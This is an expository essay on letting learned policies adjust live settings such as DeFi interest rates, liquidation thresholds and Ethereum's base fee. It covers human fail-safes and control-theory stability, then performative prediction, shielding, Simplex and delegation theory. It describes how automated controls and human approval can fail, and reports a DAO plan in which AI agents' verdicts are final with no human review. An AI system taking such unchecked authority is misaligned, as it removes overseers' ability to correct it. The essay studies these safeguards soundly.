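# Letting Learned Policies Adjust the Live Settings of Institutions and Platforms, with Human Fail-Safes

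## Settings, learned policies and fail-safes: the basic parts

A *governance parameter* is a numerical setting that determines how an institution or online platform treats its users, such as a central bank's interest rate, a pension scheme's contribution rate, or the score at which a social network removes a post. Officials and voters have usually changed these settings themselves, and engineers have tied some of them to fixed formulas. A newer proposal is to let a *learned policy* change them. A learned policy is a mapping from observed conditions to changes in a setting, obtained by training on data or in simulation. Researchers and platform operators disagree about whether such a policy can safely change settings while people depend on them, and about which powers humans need to keep.

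### The interest rate of a lending pool

In decentralised finance, or DeFi, people lend to each other through smart contracts, programs on a blockchain that hold the money and carry out the rules. Depositors earn interest by putting an asset into a common pool, and borrowers pay interest to draw on it. Aave is the largest such lender by total value locked, the value of the assets its contracts hold (Chiu and Danisman, *DeFi Lending*, 2026).

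The rate depends on *utilisation*, the share of the deposited money that borrowers have taken out. Aave's *Interest Rate Strategy* gives a formula made of two straight lines. They meet at the *kink*, above which the rate climbs steeply, and which Sui's *Interest Rates*, a guide for developers on another blockchain, puts at 80% in the typical case. With U for utilisation and K for the kink:

rate = base + slope1 × U/K, when U is at or below K

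rate = base + slope1 + slope2 × (U − K)/(1 − K), when U is above K

Suppose the kink is at 80%, the base is zero, slope1 is 4% and slope2 is 60%. With $100 million deposited and $80 million lent out, borrowers pay 4% a year. Then one large depositor withdraws $10 million. The amount lent out hasn't changed, but utilisation rises to 80/90, or 88.9%, and the borrowing rate rises to about 30.7%.

The depositors who stayed benefit, at least at first. If the pool keeps a tenth of the interest for its reserves, their yield rises from 2.9% to about 24.5%. Aave's *Borrow Interest Rate* explains that the curve is meant to bring in repayments and new deposits by charging a high rate when money is scarce.

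Borrowers pay for it, some far more than others. *Automation of the Slope2 Parameter via Risk Oracles* (2025), by the risk-management firm Chaos Labs, describes "loopers", who borrow against an asset to buy more of the same kind, until they hold five to ten times their own money. Their margin is often only 0.2 to 0.8 percentage points. A looper with $10,000 of her own and $90,000 borrowed, holding assets that yield 3%, would lose about $67 a day at the new rate.

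The depositors' gain is not secure either. According to Chaos Labs, borrowers react to the spike at once but new deposits arrive slowly, so loans and deposits shrink together, and the remaining depositors may find no cash in the pool to withdraw. A very large depositor can profit by withdrawing part of a holding to push the rate up and collecting the higher rate on the rest. Chaos Labs was arguing for its own mechanism, but the arithmetic of the curve supports its account.

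### Collateral and liquidation

DeFi lenders require borrowers to pledge *collateral*, an asset worth more than the loan, instead of checking their credit. Aave's *Health Factor* gives the example of a borrower who pledges $10,000 of ether and borrows $6,000. Ether's liquidation threshold, which is a governance parameter, is 80%. The health factor is the collateral times the threshold, divided by the debt, which here is 10,000 × 0.8 / 6,000, or 1.33. When it falls below 1, the collateral no longer covers the loan by the required margin, and the loan is open to *liquidation*, the forced sale of collateral.

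For that to happen, the ether would have to lose more than a quarter of its value and drop below $7,500. If it drops to $7,400, outsiders may repay the debt in exchange for collateral of the same value plus a bonus. A worked example from Morpho, another lender, uses a bonus of 5%. At that rate, someone who repays the whole $6,000 receives $6,300 of ether. The borrower keeps the remaining $1,100 of ether and the money she borrowed, so the sale costs her $300. In a faster crash, the collateral may be worth less than the debt. The shortfall is then *bad debt*, and the lenders bear it.

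A change of setting can do the same harm even if the price does not fall. If the threshold were cut from 80% to 59%, the health factor of the original loan would be 0.98 and the ether could be sold. Restoring the threshold to 80% an hour later would not reverse a sale made in the meantime.

### Three ways to change a setting

The oldest way to change a setting is for people to decide. At Aave, members of a decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) use tokens to vote on rule changes. In *Auto.gov*, Xu, Feng and colleagues (2023) trace a January 2021 proposal to raise one liquidation threshold, which was rejected after three weeks of forum debate. They also found that Aave's risk settings often stayed constant while volatility, trading volume and utilisation varied widely. Voters may have neglected the settings, or they may equally have thought the margins were wide enough.

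A *feedback rule* is a fixed, hand-written formula that changes a setting in response to a measured outcome. The two-slope curve is a feedback rule that sets the rate from utilisation. Nothing in it is learned, and any borrower can calculate the rate in advance. But people still have to choose the curve's own settings, the kink and the slopes, instead of choosing the rate directly.

A learned policy replaces the formula with whatever training produces. Qu, Gogol and colleagues (2025), in *From Rules to Rewards*, trained one for Aave's rates. Its inputs include liquidity, debt, deposit and borrowing volumes, current rates and several measures of volatility. Its outputs are a change in the depositors' rate and a change in the borrowers' rate. The method was offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm works from a fixed record of past situations and actions towards choices with a higher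 total reward, without trying anything out on live users. The record held daily data on two assets from March 2021 to February 2025, and the reward for each step was:

reward = −α(U − U\*)² − βB + βλS − γ(Δb² + Δr²)

U\* is the target utilisation, B the borrowing rate, S the depositors' rate, and Δb and Δr the changes in the two rates. The other Greek letters are weights that the researchers choose. A policy scores well if utilisation stays near the target, the borrowing rate is low, the depositors' rate is high, and both rates change little. The sum does not include liquidations, so training does not directly reward the policy for avoiding them.

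On the historical data, the policy moved rates earlier and in smaller steps than Aave's curve did, which Qu and colleagues interpret as better pricing of risk. But the borrowers in that data were responding to Aave's rates, so the data cannot show how they would have responded to the policy's rates.

Some designs fall between a rule and a learned policy. *AgileRate* (2024) uses a hand-written model of borrowers and lenders, estimates from incoming data how strongly each group responds to the rate, and solves for the rate that should bring utilisation to its target. While its estimates are poor, it adds random variation to the rate to learn faster, which amounts to a small experiment on the people paying it.

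A learned policy can use many inputs at once and can adapt when behaviour changes. LlamaRisk, which is partly funded by Aave's DAO, gave grounds for wanting both in its reply to the Chaos Labs proposal. In records from June to August 2025, it found that borrowers repaid in waves. When the rate on ether loans crossed 4%, repayments were higher by about 4,013 ether an hour. It also found that the sensitivity of borrowers of the dollar token USDT changed from month to month, so a formula with thresholds fitted to one month would soon be out of date.

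A policy trained on that month would have the same fault, and it would be harder to spot. Anyone can read a slope and dispute it, but nobody can tell from a neural network's weights what rate it will produce in a market unlike the training data, where a wrong rate does the most harm. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), a paper on democracy in DAOs, warns that an agent confined to one DAO's data may miss a change in the wider economy, and that people who trust the agent too much may miss it too.

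### One adjustment, from measurement to correction

An automatic change of a setting goes through six steps: measure, propose, check, apply, observe, correct. In DeFi, two components share this work. A *risk oracle* is an off-chain program that publishes recommended settings for a lending market. A *risk steward* is a smart contract, or the people who operate it, allowed to change the market's settings within limits set by vote. Chaos Labs proposed this pairing to Aave, and *Verifiable Off-Chain Governance* (Hartnell and Battaglia, 2024) describes a similar arrangement for DAOs in general. Neither arrangement requires a learned policy, because the oracle's recommendation can also come from a formula or a simulation. The steward applies the same checks in every case.

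**Measure.** The system reads prices, utilisation and other conditions. A false price here corrupts every later step, so *monitoring* has to cover the inputs as well as the results. Hartnell and Battaglia propose pausing the system when data are missing. A pause needs a *fallback setting*, a value chosen in advance that applies when the automatic system is stopped or fails. Without one, the last value stays in force even if it is out of date.

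**Propose.** The policy or rule produces a new value for the setting. Before operators switch to a new version of the policy or rule, they can run it beside the old one, without letting it change the setting, and compare the two. Hartnell and Battaglia call this shadow execution.

Most of the preventive fail-safes are part of the **check**. A *bound* is the lowest or highest value that an automatic change may set. Chaos Labs gives 80% a year as an example of a ceiling on the borrowing rate. A *rate limit* caps how far a setting may move in a given time. The steward in Chaos Labs' pilot could raise caps on deposits and loans to at most twice their current level. Three doublings in a row would multiply a cap by eight, so a limit on the size of each change also needs a minimum interval between changes or an absolute ceiling.

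A *consistency check* tests, before a change takes effect, that the settings taken together still satisfy a stated condition. Bounds on individual settings are not enough. Aave's older documentation, for example, uses a maximum loan of 75% of the collateral and a liquidation threshold of 80%. If someone lowered the threshold to 74% without changing the maximum loan, each number would still look reasonable, but a customer who borrowed the maximum would be open to liquidation immediately. Human approval also belongs at this step, because a person who actually examines the change can catch an error that nobody thought to write a check for.

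**Apply.** The new value takes effect immediately or after a *timelock*, a required wait between announcing a change and applying it. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (2026), which borrows the timelock from DeFi, describes it as a window for detecting and rejecting a malicious change, and notes that DeFi lenders typically set longer waits for changes to core rules than for routine adjustments. The wait also gives users time to add collateral or leave. However, the old setting stays in force during the wait, which may be the greater danger in a crash.

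In the observation step, operators compare what happened with what they expected. They check, for example, whether utilisation fell and which borrowers lost collateral. Some effects appear within minutes, but others, such as new deposits, take much longer, so a system that measures again too soon may correct for a shortage that was already ending.

**Correct.** An *override* is a human's power to block, stop or replace an automatic change. A *rollback* returns the setting to its earlier value. It does not return the ether in the loan above, so the borrower needs a *remedy*, meaning compensation or repair for effects a rollback cannot undo.

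### Four degrees of delegation

An institution or platform can choose how much of this cycle to hand over. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that a developer can set a system's autonomy separately from its capability. Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), ExxonMobil staff, make the same distinction in their framework, *Separating Capability from Permission*, and give the example of an employee who could do a task alone but still needs a signature. Both works sort AI agents into five levels, but four are enough for settings.

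| The system | What people still do | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| advises | choose and enter every value | bad advice spoils human decisions |
| acts after approval | accept or refuse each change | approval without scrutiny |
| acts within bounds | write the bounds, watch, stop the system | errors in the design of the bounds |
| also changes the bounds or the objective | at most, switch it off | no fixed standard left to check against |

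Human approval may be less safe than it looks. Feng and colleagues warn that a user whose only task is to approve can drift into rubber-stamping, and they leave open how to prevent it. A reviewer who has accepted two hundred sensible recommendations is less likely to examine the next one carefully.

Aave's automatic settings operate at the degree called action within bounds, which economists have studied formally as bounded delegation. At this degree, people no longer examine individual changes, so the quality of human control depends on work done beforehand. Zheng and colleagues expect failures at the corresponding level to come more often from design errors than from faulty execution.

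Handing over the bounds or the objective differs in kind from handing over the settings. Even at the highest level in Zheng and colleagues' framework, humans set the policy and its boundaries before operation begins. *QOC DAO* (2025) comes closer to full delegation. In the last phase of its plan, AI agents that simulate groups of stakeholders evaluate every proposal, and their combined verdict is final, with no human review. *QOC DAO* presents this as faster and more impartial.

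One platform can use several degrees of automation at once. Zheng and colleagues use reversibility as one test of how much freedom to give an agent. They contrast an agent that commits code, which programmers can revert, with one that sends commands to a chemical plant. By that test, a cap on new deposits is a better candidate for automation than a liquidation threshold.

### Speed against control

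Advocates of automation start with the delays caused by human review. Qu and colleagues say that voting was too slow during the contagion from the failure of the exchange FTX in late 2022 and when the dollar token USDC lost its peg in March 2023. Chaos Labs also cites the workload, since there are hundreds of markets and thousands of variables, and someone must prepare each change by hand for a vote. Rahul Chandel, an engineer, makes the general case in *We Need AI Systems That Can Govern Themselves*, published in Communications of the ACM. He reports that compliance reviews held up new algorithms for weeks on a messaging platform that handled two million messages a second.

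Aave's two-slope interest rate curve already reacts as soon as utilisation changes. The delay that advocates complain about is in changing the curve itself. A fast response also helps only if it is the right one. In 2025 Chaos Labs proposed making the rate climb more gradually, because the instant spike was driving borrowers out before deposits could return.

Critics say that delegation on these terms leaves people only nominally in charge. *Slaying the Dragon* warns of systems whose workings participants cannot inspect, and of automated decisions that push dissenting voices aside. A reader of Chandel's article objected that governance requires a separation between those who rule and those who are ruled, and that logs do not guarantee accountability when decisions are made faster than anyone can audit them. Chandel answered that humans would write the rules, that he had routine compliance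 in mind, and that a system facing a high-stakes case should stop and call a person. This answer concedes a good deal, but the system must still recognise which cases are high-stakes, which Feng and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

The better reply to the critics holds even if nobody understands the policy. In the discussion of Chaos Labs' proposal, BGD Labs, a developer for Aave, argued that the blockchain can constrain any outside input, whatever produced it, so a user with a healthy loan should hardly notice an automatic change. This is a strong argument for tight bounds, and it applies to a learned policy as much as to a formula. However, it does not cover loans that are already close to liquidation. Cutting a liquidation threshold from 80% to 78%, which most bounds would allow, lowers a loan's health factor from 1.02 to 0.99, and a loan can be liquidated once its health factor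 falls below 1.

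## Theory: keeping automatic adjustment stable and within limits

Bounds limit how far an automatic system can move a setting, but the system can still swing the setting back and forth between them indefinitely. If the setting is a liquidation threshold, each drop can cause a borrower to lose collateral. Control theory, the mathematics of systems that correct themselves, gives the conditions under which such swings die out.

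### The simplest feedback loop

Suppose the operators of a lending pool want utilisation of 80%. Write e for the error, the measured utilisation minus the target, in percentage points. Let s be the number of points by which utilisation falls when the borrowing rate rises by one point, and k the number of points by which the rule raises the rate for each point of error. An error of e makes the rule raise the rate by k × e, and utilisation then falls by ks × e:

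next error = e − ks × e = (1 − ks) × e

Each period multiplies the error by 1 − ks. The error dies out only if that factor lies between −1 and 1, so ks must lie between 0 and 2. If ks is below 1, utilisation approaches the target from one side. Between 1 and 2, it overshoots every time, but by less and less. Above 2, each correction leaves a larger error than before.

Now let the measurement arrive one period late, so that the rule corrects the previous error instead of the present one:

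next error = e − ks × (previous e)

Substituting an error that changes by a constant factor z each period gives z² − z + ks = 0. When ks is above 1/4, the two solutions are complex numbers with absolute value √(ks), so the error oscillates, and the oscillation shrinks only if ks is below 1. One period of delay therefore halves the limit on ks to 1, and a second lowers it to about 0.62.

Take s = 2 and k = 0.4, so that ks = 0.8, and start with utilisation 2 points above target. Then let users become twice as responsive, with s = 4, while the rule stays the same. The error develops as follows:

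| Period | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ks = 0.8, no delay | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ks = 0.8, delayed | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.4 | −1.2 | −1.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| ks = 1.6, no delay | 2.0 | −1.2 | 0.7 | −0.4 | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| ks = 1.6, delayed | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.2 | −4.4 | −2.5 | 4.6 | 8.5 | 1.2 | −12.4 |

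With the more responsive users, the loop overshoots but still settles if its measurements are current. If the measurements are delayed, it diverges, and by period 8 utilisation is more than 12 points below target.

The designer chooses k, but s depends on the users and can change without warning. LlamaRisk found that the sensitivity of USDT borrowers, which corresponds to s, shifted from month to month. For the delayed loop to stay stable if s doubles, the designer has to keep ks below 0.5 at today's value of s, which makes corrections slower.

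A learned policy's k varies from state to state. Near any given state, it is the amount the policy's output changes for each point of measured error. A neural network can have a small k throughout the range of its training data and a large one just outside it, so a test under ordinary conditions may miss the instability.

### Ethereum's base fee

Ethereum, the blockchain on which Aave began, has run a loop of this kind since 2021. It groups transactions into blocks, and each block has room for a limited amount of computation, measured in units called gas. Every transaction pays a base fee per unit of gas. Buterin, Conner and colleagues (2019), in *EIP-1559*, specified a feedback rule for that fee, with nothing learned in it:

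new fee = old fee × (1 + d × (g − T)/T)

Here g is the gas used by the latest block, T is the target, which is half the maximum, and d is 1/8. A full block raises the fee by 12.5%, an empty one lowers it by 12.5%, and a block at the target leaves it unchanged. So d sets both the strength of the correction and the most the fee can change in one block. Buterin and colleagues wanted this limit so that wallets could predict the next fee. They also had the protocol destroy the base fee instead of paying it to the miners who assembled the blocks, because receiving it would have given miners a reason to push it up. Aave's curve lacks this protection, since the depositors who can move utilisation also collect the interest.

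Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, asked whether the fee settles when demand is constant. In their model each user has a maximum fee, and the answer depends on how much those maximums differ. In one case they spread the maximums evenly over a range whose width is a fraction w of the average maximum, and let just enough transactions arrive to fill a maximum-size block. A 1% rise in the fee then prices out a fraction 0.01/w of the users. Because the target is half a maximum-size block, the load falls by 0.02/w of the target, so ks is 2d/w.

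The fee settles if the maximums run from 75 to 125, where w is 0.5 and ks is 0.5. It never settles if they run from 95 to 105, where ks is 2.5, because users who value a transaction about equally leave at about the same price and come back together. In one of the paper's examples, 3,000 transactions with maximums between 200 and 230 compete for each block of 1,000, and the blocks swing between full and empty even though demand never changes.

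Leonardos and colleagues also proved that for every d, however small, some population of users makes the fee *chaotic*, so no choice of d is safe for every population. Chaotic here means that the fee has cycles of every length, and that a vast set of starting points gives paths that repeatedly draw together and separate. In practice, nobody can predict such a fee far ahead. The rule does guarantee in this model that the fee ends up within 12.5% of the level that would balance demand, but the block load swings more widely.

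Their 720 simulated runs, with demand that varied over time, point to a practical cause of the violent swings. Nodes, the computers that run the network, can keep or discard waiting transactions whose maximum is now below the fee. When nodes kept these transactions, a backlog built up and became payable all at once as the fee came down. When nodes discarded them immediately, the swings almost disappeared. A lending pool could build up a similar backlog if many borrowers were waiting for the same rate.

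Chaos does little harm to the rule's main purpose. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022), in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets*, proved that the long-run average block size is never below target and at most about 6.3% above it, whatever the demand. The average can exceed the target because a 12.5% rise followed by a 12.5% fall leaves the fee at 98.4% of its starting value. If blocks were only ever full or empty, slightly more than half would therefore have to be full to keep the fee from sinking. The measured average was 2.9% over target at first and 2.0% after Ethereum changed how it produces blocks in 2022. A version of the rule with exponential steps would hit the target exactly on average.

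The same oscillation can be acceptable in a transaction fee and unacceptable in a liquidation threshold. A user who finds one block too expensive can wait for the next, so it is mostly enough for the fee to be correct on average. But a correct average doesn't help a borrower whose collateral is sold during a swing.

Loops can also disturb each other. *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems* (2026) examines connected blockchains that each run their own fee rule, where a disturbance on one spreads to the others. Two loops that are stable alone can be unstable when connected. Suppose two pools each have ks = 1.5. Alone, each pool multiplies its error by −0.5 every period and settles. Now suppose a higher rate in one pool drives borrowers to the other, so that each correction also passes 0.6 of the error to the neighbour. If the pools start with opposite errors,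 each period multiplies those errors by 1 − 1.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, and the swings grow even though each pool would pass a test on its own.

### When people react to the policy

So far we have assumed that s can be measured from past data. The economist Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that such measurements mislead when the policy changes, because people's past behaviour reflected what they expected the old policy to do (the *Lucas critique*). Borrowers who know that Aave's rate can jump within minutes have reason to repay at the first sign of scarcity. If the policy raised the rate gradually, they might keep their loans for days, so a response estimated from the old data would overstate how fast they repay. This objection applies to the policy that Qu and colleagues trained on Aave's history.

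*Goodhart's law*, which the economist Charles Goodhart formulated in 1975, is that a statistical regularity tends to break down once an authority uses it for control. Utilisation is a fair sign of scarce cash as long as nobody gains by manipulating the figure. Once the rate follows utilisation, high utilisation may only mean that a large depositor is trying to push the rate up.

The usual response in machine learning is to retrain the model on newer data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when that succeeds. They call a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it predicts. For example, a bank that rates an applicant as risky charges her a high interest rate, which makes her more likely to default. Each new model changes people's behaviour, and the bank fits the next model to the resulting data. Retraining has converged when it returns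 the model already in use.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how far the data shift when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. β limits how abruptly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least curvature it has anywhere. Each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which plays the same part as the size of 1 − ks in the lending pool. With ε = 0.3, β = 2 and γ = 1, the distance shrinks by at least 40% a round. If people become twice as responsive, the factor is 1.2 and the guarantee is gone.

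If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining may never settle. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, restates this limit. In one counterexample, people's behaviour jumps when the model crosses a threshold, and retraining alternates between two models for ever. Lending markets may contain such jumps, since LlamaRisk saw a wave of repayments when the rate on ether loans crossed 4%. The curvature condition is a more general obstacle. A neural network's loss does not meet it, so the theorem does not cover most modern learned policies.

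The same paper tested retraining a classifier on 18,357 real credit records with simulated applicant reactions. A formula determined how applicants changed three of their ten features, such as the number of open credit lines. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants were not very responsive, and failed to settle when they were highly responsive. Because the reactions were simulated, the experiment confirms the mathematics but does not measure how responsive real people are.

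A stable model is not necessarily the most accurate one, and the most accurate one can be bad for the people it scores. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin, but their formula can also describe a bank with two groups of applicants. With μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, 70% of the riskier group would default if the bank treated both groups alike. The stable model predicts 75%, so the bank charges that group a higher interest rate, and 75% do default. The model with the lowest average error predicts 83%, and 77% default. It overestimates that group's default rate but is more accurate overall, because its exaggerated predictions push the two groups further apart and make their outcomes easier to predict. An institution that rewards a policy for accuracy alone may therefore reward it for steering people.

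*Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) proves that retraining converges for a broader class of problems when it uses data from earlier models as well as the latest one. The older data damp the reaction to the newest shift, much as a smaller k does.

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) deals with planners whose surroundings react to them. The planner keeps a safety margin based on its prediction errors, but each new policy changes how others behave and therefore how large the margin must be. An update is guaranteed to bring the margin closer to its stable value only when the error in estimating the margin is less than (1 − κ) times the current distance to that value, where κ is the strength of the reaction. With κ = 0.6, the error must be less than 2 units when the margin is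 5 units from its stable value, and less than 0.2 units when it is half a unit away. The guarantee disappears once κ reaches 1.

Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the response stays fixed over time, so the same model produces the same data whenever the institution deploys it. That assumption fails when people learn how a policy works, tell each other and build tools to exploit it, even if the policy never changes.

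### What the technical safeguards guarantee

If nobody can prove that a learned policy will behave well, engineers can restrict what it can do or test it before it takes over. Each method gives a precise guarantee, but only under an assumption that can fail in a live market.

The simplest method is to push every update back inside fixed bounds. *Selection as Power* (De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz, 2026) tested this in simulation at the bank Grupo Santander. A learned system chose which of seven financial AI agents should handle a task, and rewards for correct results made it favour some agents over others. After 250 steps of a fraud-detection task, the leading agent had all of the selection probability without bounds and 94.2% with them.

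A share of 94% is close to dominance, although De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz present this result as preventing irreversible dominance. In a third scenario the system never reached the bounds, so the results with and without them were identical. Projection guarantees only that the numbers stay inside the bounds, so the protection depends on how well the bounds are chosen. The simulation also assumed an evaluator that never errs and a mix of tasks that does not change. The system raises an alarm whenever it has to pull an update back, and this feature is worth copying because a policy that keeps pushing against its bounds is evidence that something is wrong with the policy or with the bounds.

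A *constrained Markov decision process* builds the limit into the training problem. An ordinary Markov decision process describes states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. The constrained version adds a cost c to each step and asks for the policy that

maximises the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ C

The constraint limits only the expected cost. Suppose the cost is the number of wrongful liquidations and the limit is ten a month. A policy that causes none in eleven months of the year and 120 in the other satisfies the constraint. So does a policy that places all ten on the same small group of borrowers every month. The designer can add separate limits for each group or for the worst months, but must anticipate the need for them. The guarantee also fails if the transition probabilities are wrong, and in a lending pool these include how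 people react.

*Shielding* checks each action the policy chooses before it reaches the live system. The monitor that does this, called the shield, uses a written safety condition and a model of what can happen next. It lets through only actions that keep the condition true under every outcome the model allows, and blocks or replaces the rest. If the model covers everything that can happen, the system never violates the condition.

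Suppose the shield must block any cut in a liquidation threshold that would expose a healthy loan to liquidation. One borrower has pledged $10,000 of ether and owes $7,200, and the threshold is 80%. If the shield's model allows for a price fall of up to 5% before anyone reacts, the shield must keep the threshold at about 76% or higher, because 9,500 × 0.76 just covers the debt. The policy lowers the threshold to 76%, and the price then falls by 8%. The health factor is now 9,200 × 0.76 / 7,200, or 0.97, which is below 1, so the loan can be liquidated. At the old threshold it would have been 1.02. The shield worked as specified, but its model excluded a fall of more than 5%. A model that allowed for larger falls would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked more useful changes, and in a severe crash it might leave no permitted action at all. A plain bound is the crudest kind of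 shield because it has no model of what happens next.

The computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed the *Simplex* arrangement for safety-critical control software. A complex controller normally runs the system, with a simple, trusted controller as the backup. A monitor switches to the backup before the system reaches a state from which the backup could not recover it. In a lending pool, a learned policy could set the rate, with the old two-slope curve as the backup. The fallback setting described earlier is the simplest possible backup, a controller whose output never changes.

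Simplex and shielding don't require knowing how the policy works internally, so they suit a closed vendor model as well as an open one. But Simplex needs a backup that can return the system to a safe state, and in a market nobody can use the laws of physics to calculate whether it will. If Chaos Labs is right that the curve's sudden spike drives out borrowers before deposits return, switching to the curve as a backup during a shortage could make the shortage worse. The monitor also needs accurate data. If the policy, the monitor and the backup all read the same false price, the backup provides no protection.

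### Testing a policy before it takes over

*High-confidence policy improvement*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2015, is a method for deciding whether a new policy may replace the old one. It estimates from recorded data how well the new policy would have done, calculates a lower bound for that estimate at a chosen confidence level, and accepts the new policy only if the bound exceeds the old policy's performance. *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* (2024) states the same rule for a driving system, which keeps its current policy unless the new policy's lower bound is higher.

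Suppose the current policy scores 100 and the candidate's estimated score is 104, with a standard error of 3. The one-sided 95% lower limit is about 104 − 1.645 × 3, or 99.1, so the operator keeps the old policy even though the new one looks better. With four times as much data, the standard error halves, the limit rises to 101.5, and the candidate passes. This caution delays good policies until there is enough evidence for them.

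Several later methods refine the test. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the idea to training language models, chooses the candidate on one part of the data and tests it on another, so that a lucky fit does not count as evidence. When the test fails, the method returns "no solution found", which the paper assumes is safe. That is reasonable if the old policy works tolerably, but keeping it during a crash may be dangerous.

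*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a new policy apply where the evidence supports it and keeps the old one in force elsewhere. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the rate of false approvals stayed at or below 5%.

The strength of the guarantee depends on the statistical method used. *Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Recommendations* (2020) calls a method "safe" if it uses strict confidence intervals and "semi-safe" if it uses a t-test or a bootstrap. The latter two need less data, but they rely on an assumption that is false, though reasonable. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) uses a t-test to check that a new policy is no less safe than the last, so it provides the weaker guarantee.

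Whichever statistical method it uses, the original test checks only one number, the performance score. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) points out this limit in earlier work by the same researchers, which required only that performance improve with high probability. If the score leaves out liquidations, as the reward in Qu and colleagues' policy does, a candidate policy can pass the test and still cause more liquidations. The later *Seldonian* algorithms let users add their own constraints, so an operator could require that liquidations do not rise.

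The standard estimate also gives more weight to recorded episodes in which the new policy would probably have made the same choices, so the method works only if the old policy tried those choices at least occasionally. A fixed curve has only ever charged one rate at a given utilisation, so its record contains no evidence about other rates. The operator would first have to vary the rate at random, as *AgileRate* does, to collect that evidence.

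Most importantly, the guarantee holds only if people respond after the change as they did before it, an assumption Lucas disputed. A 95% confidence level accounts for sampling error, but not for a change in behaviour. Repeated testing also weakens the guarantee. An operator who tested a new candidate every week for a year at the 5% level, with every candidate in fact worse than the current policy, could have a 93% chance of approving at least one. The steady improvement that *Automated Driving with Evolution Capability* expects from successive updates therefore does not follow unless the operator also controls the error over the whole series of tests.

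*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify a policy it trained itself but cannot make someone else's policy safe, which leaves a further gap for an institution that buys a finished model. The paper's alternative is to reject some of the model's proposed actions so that the expected risk stays under a chosen limit. That would help with a closed vendor model, but the limit again applies to an average.

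### The price of moving slowly

Rate limits need fewer assumptions than any of these methods because they restrict the size of each step, whatever the cause. Without a limit, the delayed loop with ks = 1.6 missed its target by 12 points after eight periods. If the rate can move by at most half a point per period, utilisation can change by at most 2 points per period, and the errors cycle through 2, 2, 0, −2, −2, 0. The loop is still not stable, but the limit replaces a growing swing with a permanent one of modest size, much as Ethereum's limit keeps a chaotic fee near its balancing level.

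A rate limit slows a correct response as much as a wrong one. Suppose a large depositor leaves that pool and utilisation jumps to 92%. The rate has to rise by 3 points to bring utilisation back down. At half a point per period, that takes at least six periods, during which depositors may be unable to withdraw. If a faulty data feed triggers the same 3-point rise, operators have those six periods to notice the error, and borrowers are overpaying by only half a point after the first. How tight the limit should be therefore depends on how quickly people can detect an error compared with how quickly a real shortage does damage.

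Deployed systems use very different update rates. Ethereum's rule needs 20 full blocks, or about four minutes, to raise the fee tenfold. According to *On the (In)stability of Adaptive Fee Mechanisms in Multi-Chain Systems*, Polkadot, another blockchain network, uses update rates as small as 0.00001, which keeps the fee stable but makes it almost a fixed tax. In Ethereum's formula, doubling the fee at that rate would take about 69,000 full blocks in a row, compared with six at Ethereum's own rate. A rule that slow hardly serves its purpose of adjusting the fee to congestion.

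A designer can also set different limits for increases and decreases. Raising a liquidation threshold puts no existing borrower at risk of immediate liquidation, so a lender might let the threshold rise quickly but fall only in small steps. But a higher threshold gives depositors less protection against bad debt, and in a falling market the slow cuts that protect borrowers leave depositors exposed for longer.

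## Theory: how much to delegate, when to wait, and when a human veto helps

Choosing the bounds for an automatic system is a case of the *delegation problem*, which economists have studied since the 1970s. A principal, such as a head office, has to make a decision but lacks the information for it. An agent, such as a local manager, has the information but prefers a somewhat different decision. The principal cannot pay the agent to choose as the principal would, and can only limit which decisions the agent may make. Allowing more decisions makes more use of the agent's knowledge but also lets the agent move further from what the principal wants.

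### The best cap on a biased agent

Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977 and solved what became the standard case. In this case, the right value of a setting, θ, is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the agent knows it. The principal's loss is the squared distance between the chosen value and θ. The agent always prefers θ + b, where b is a constant bias towards high values. Holmström proved that the best list of allowed values is an unbroken interval, here every value up to a cap.

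Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, state the condition that fixes the cap. When the agent chooses the cap, the principal learns only that θ is at or above some level t, at which his preferred value t + b just equals the cap. The cap should therefore equal the average of θ above t:

t + b = (1 + t)/2

This gives t = 1 − 2b and a cap of 1 − b. The expected loss is then b² − 4b³/3.

If the right borrowing rate is between 0 and 20% and the agent always wants a rate 6 points too high, b is 0.3 and the best cap is 0.7 of the range, or 14%.

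| Arrangement, with b = 0.3 | Expected loss | Root-mean-square error in the rate |
|---|---|---|
| full freedom, even above 1 | 0.090 | 6.0 points |
| fixed setting of 0.5 | 0.083 | 5.8 points |
| freedom up to 0.7 | 0.054 | 4.6 points |

Without a cap, this agent does slightly worse than a fixed rate of 10%. With the cap, he does clearly better, although his knowledge affects the rate only when θ is below 0.4. The cap falls as b grows. At b = 0.5 the cap is also 0.5, which is the principal's best guess, and the agent would always choose it. She should therefore not delegate when b is 0.5 or higher.

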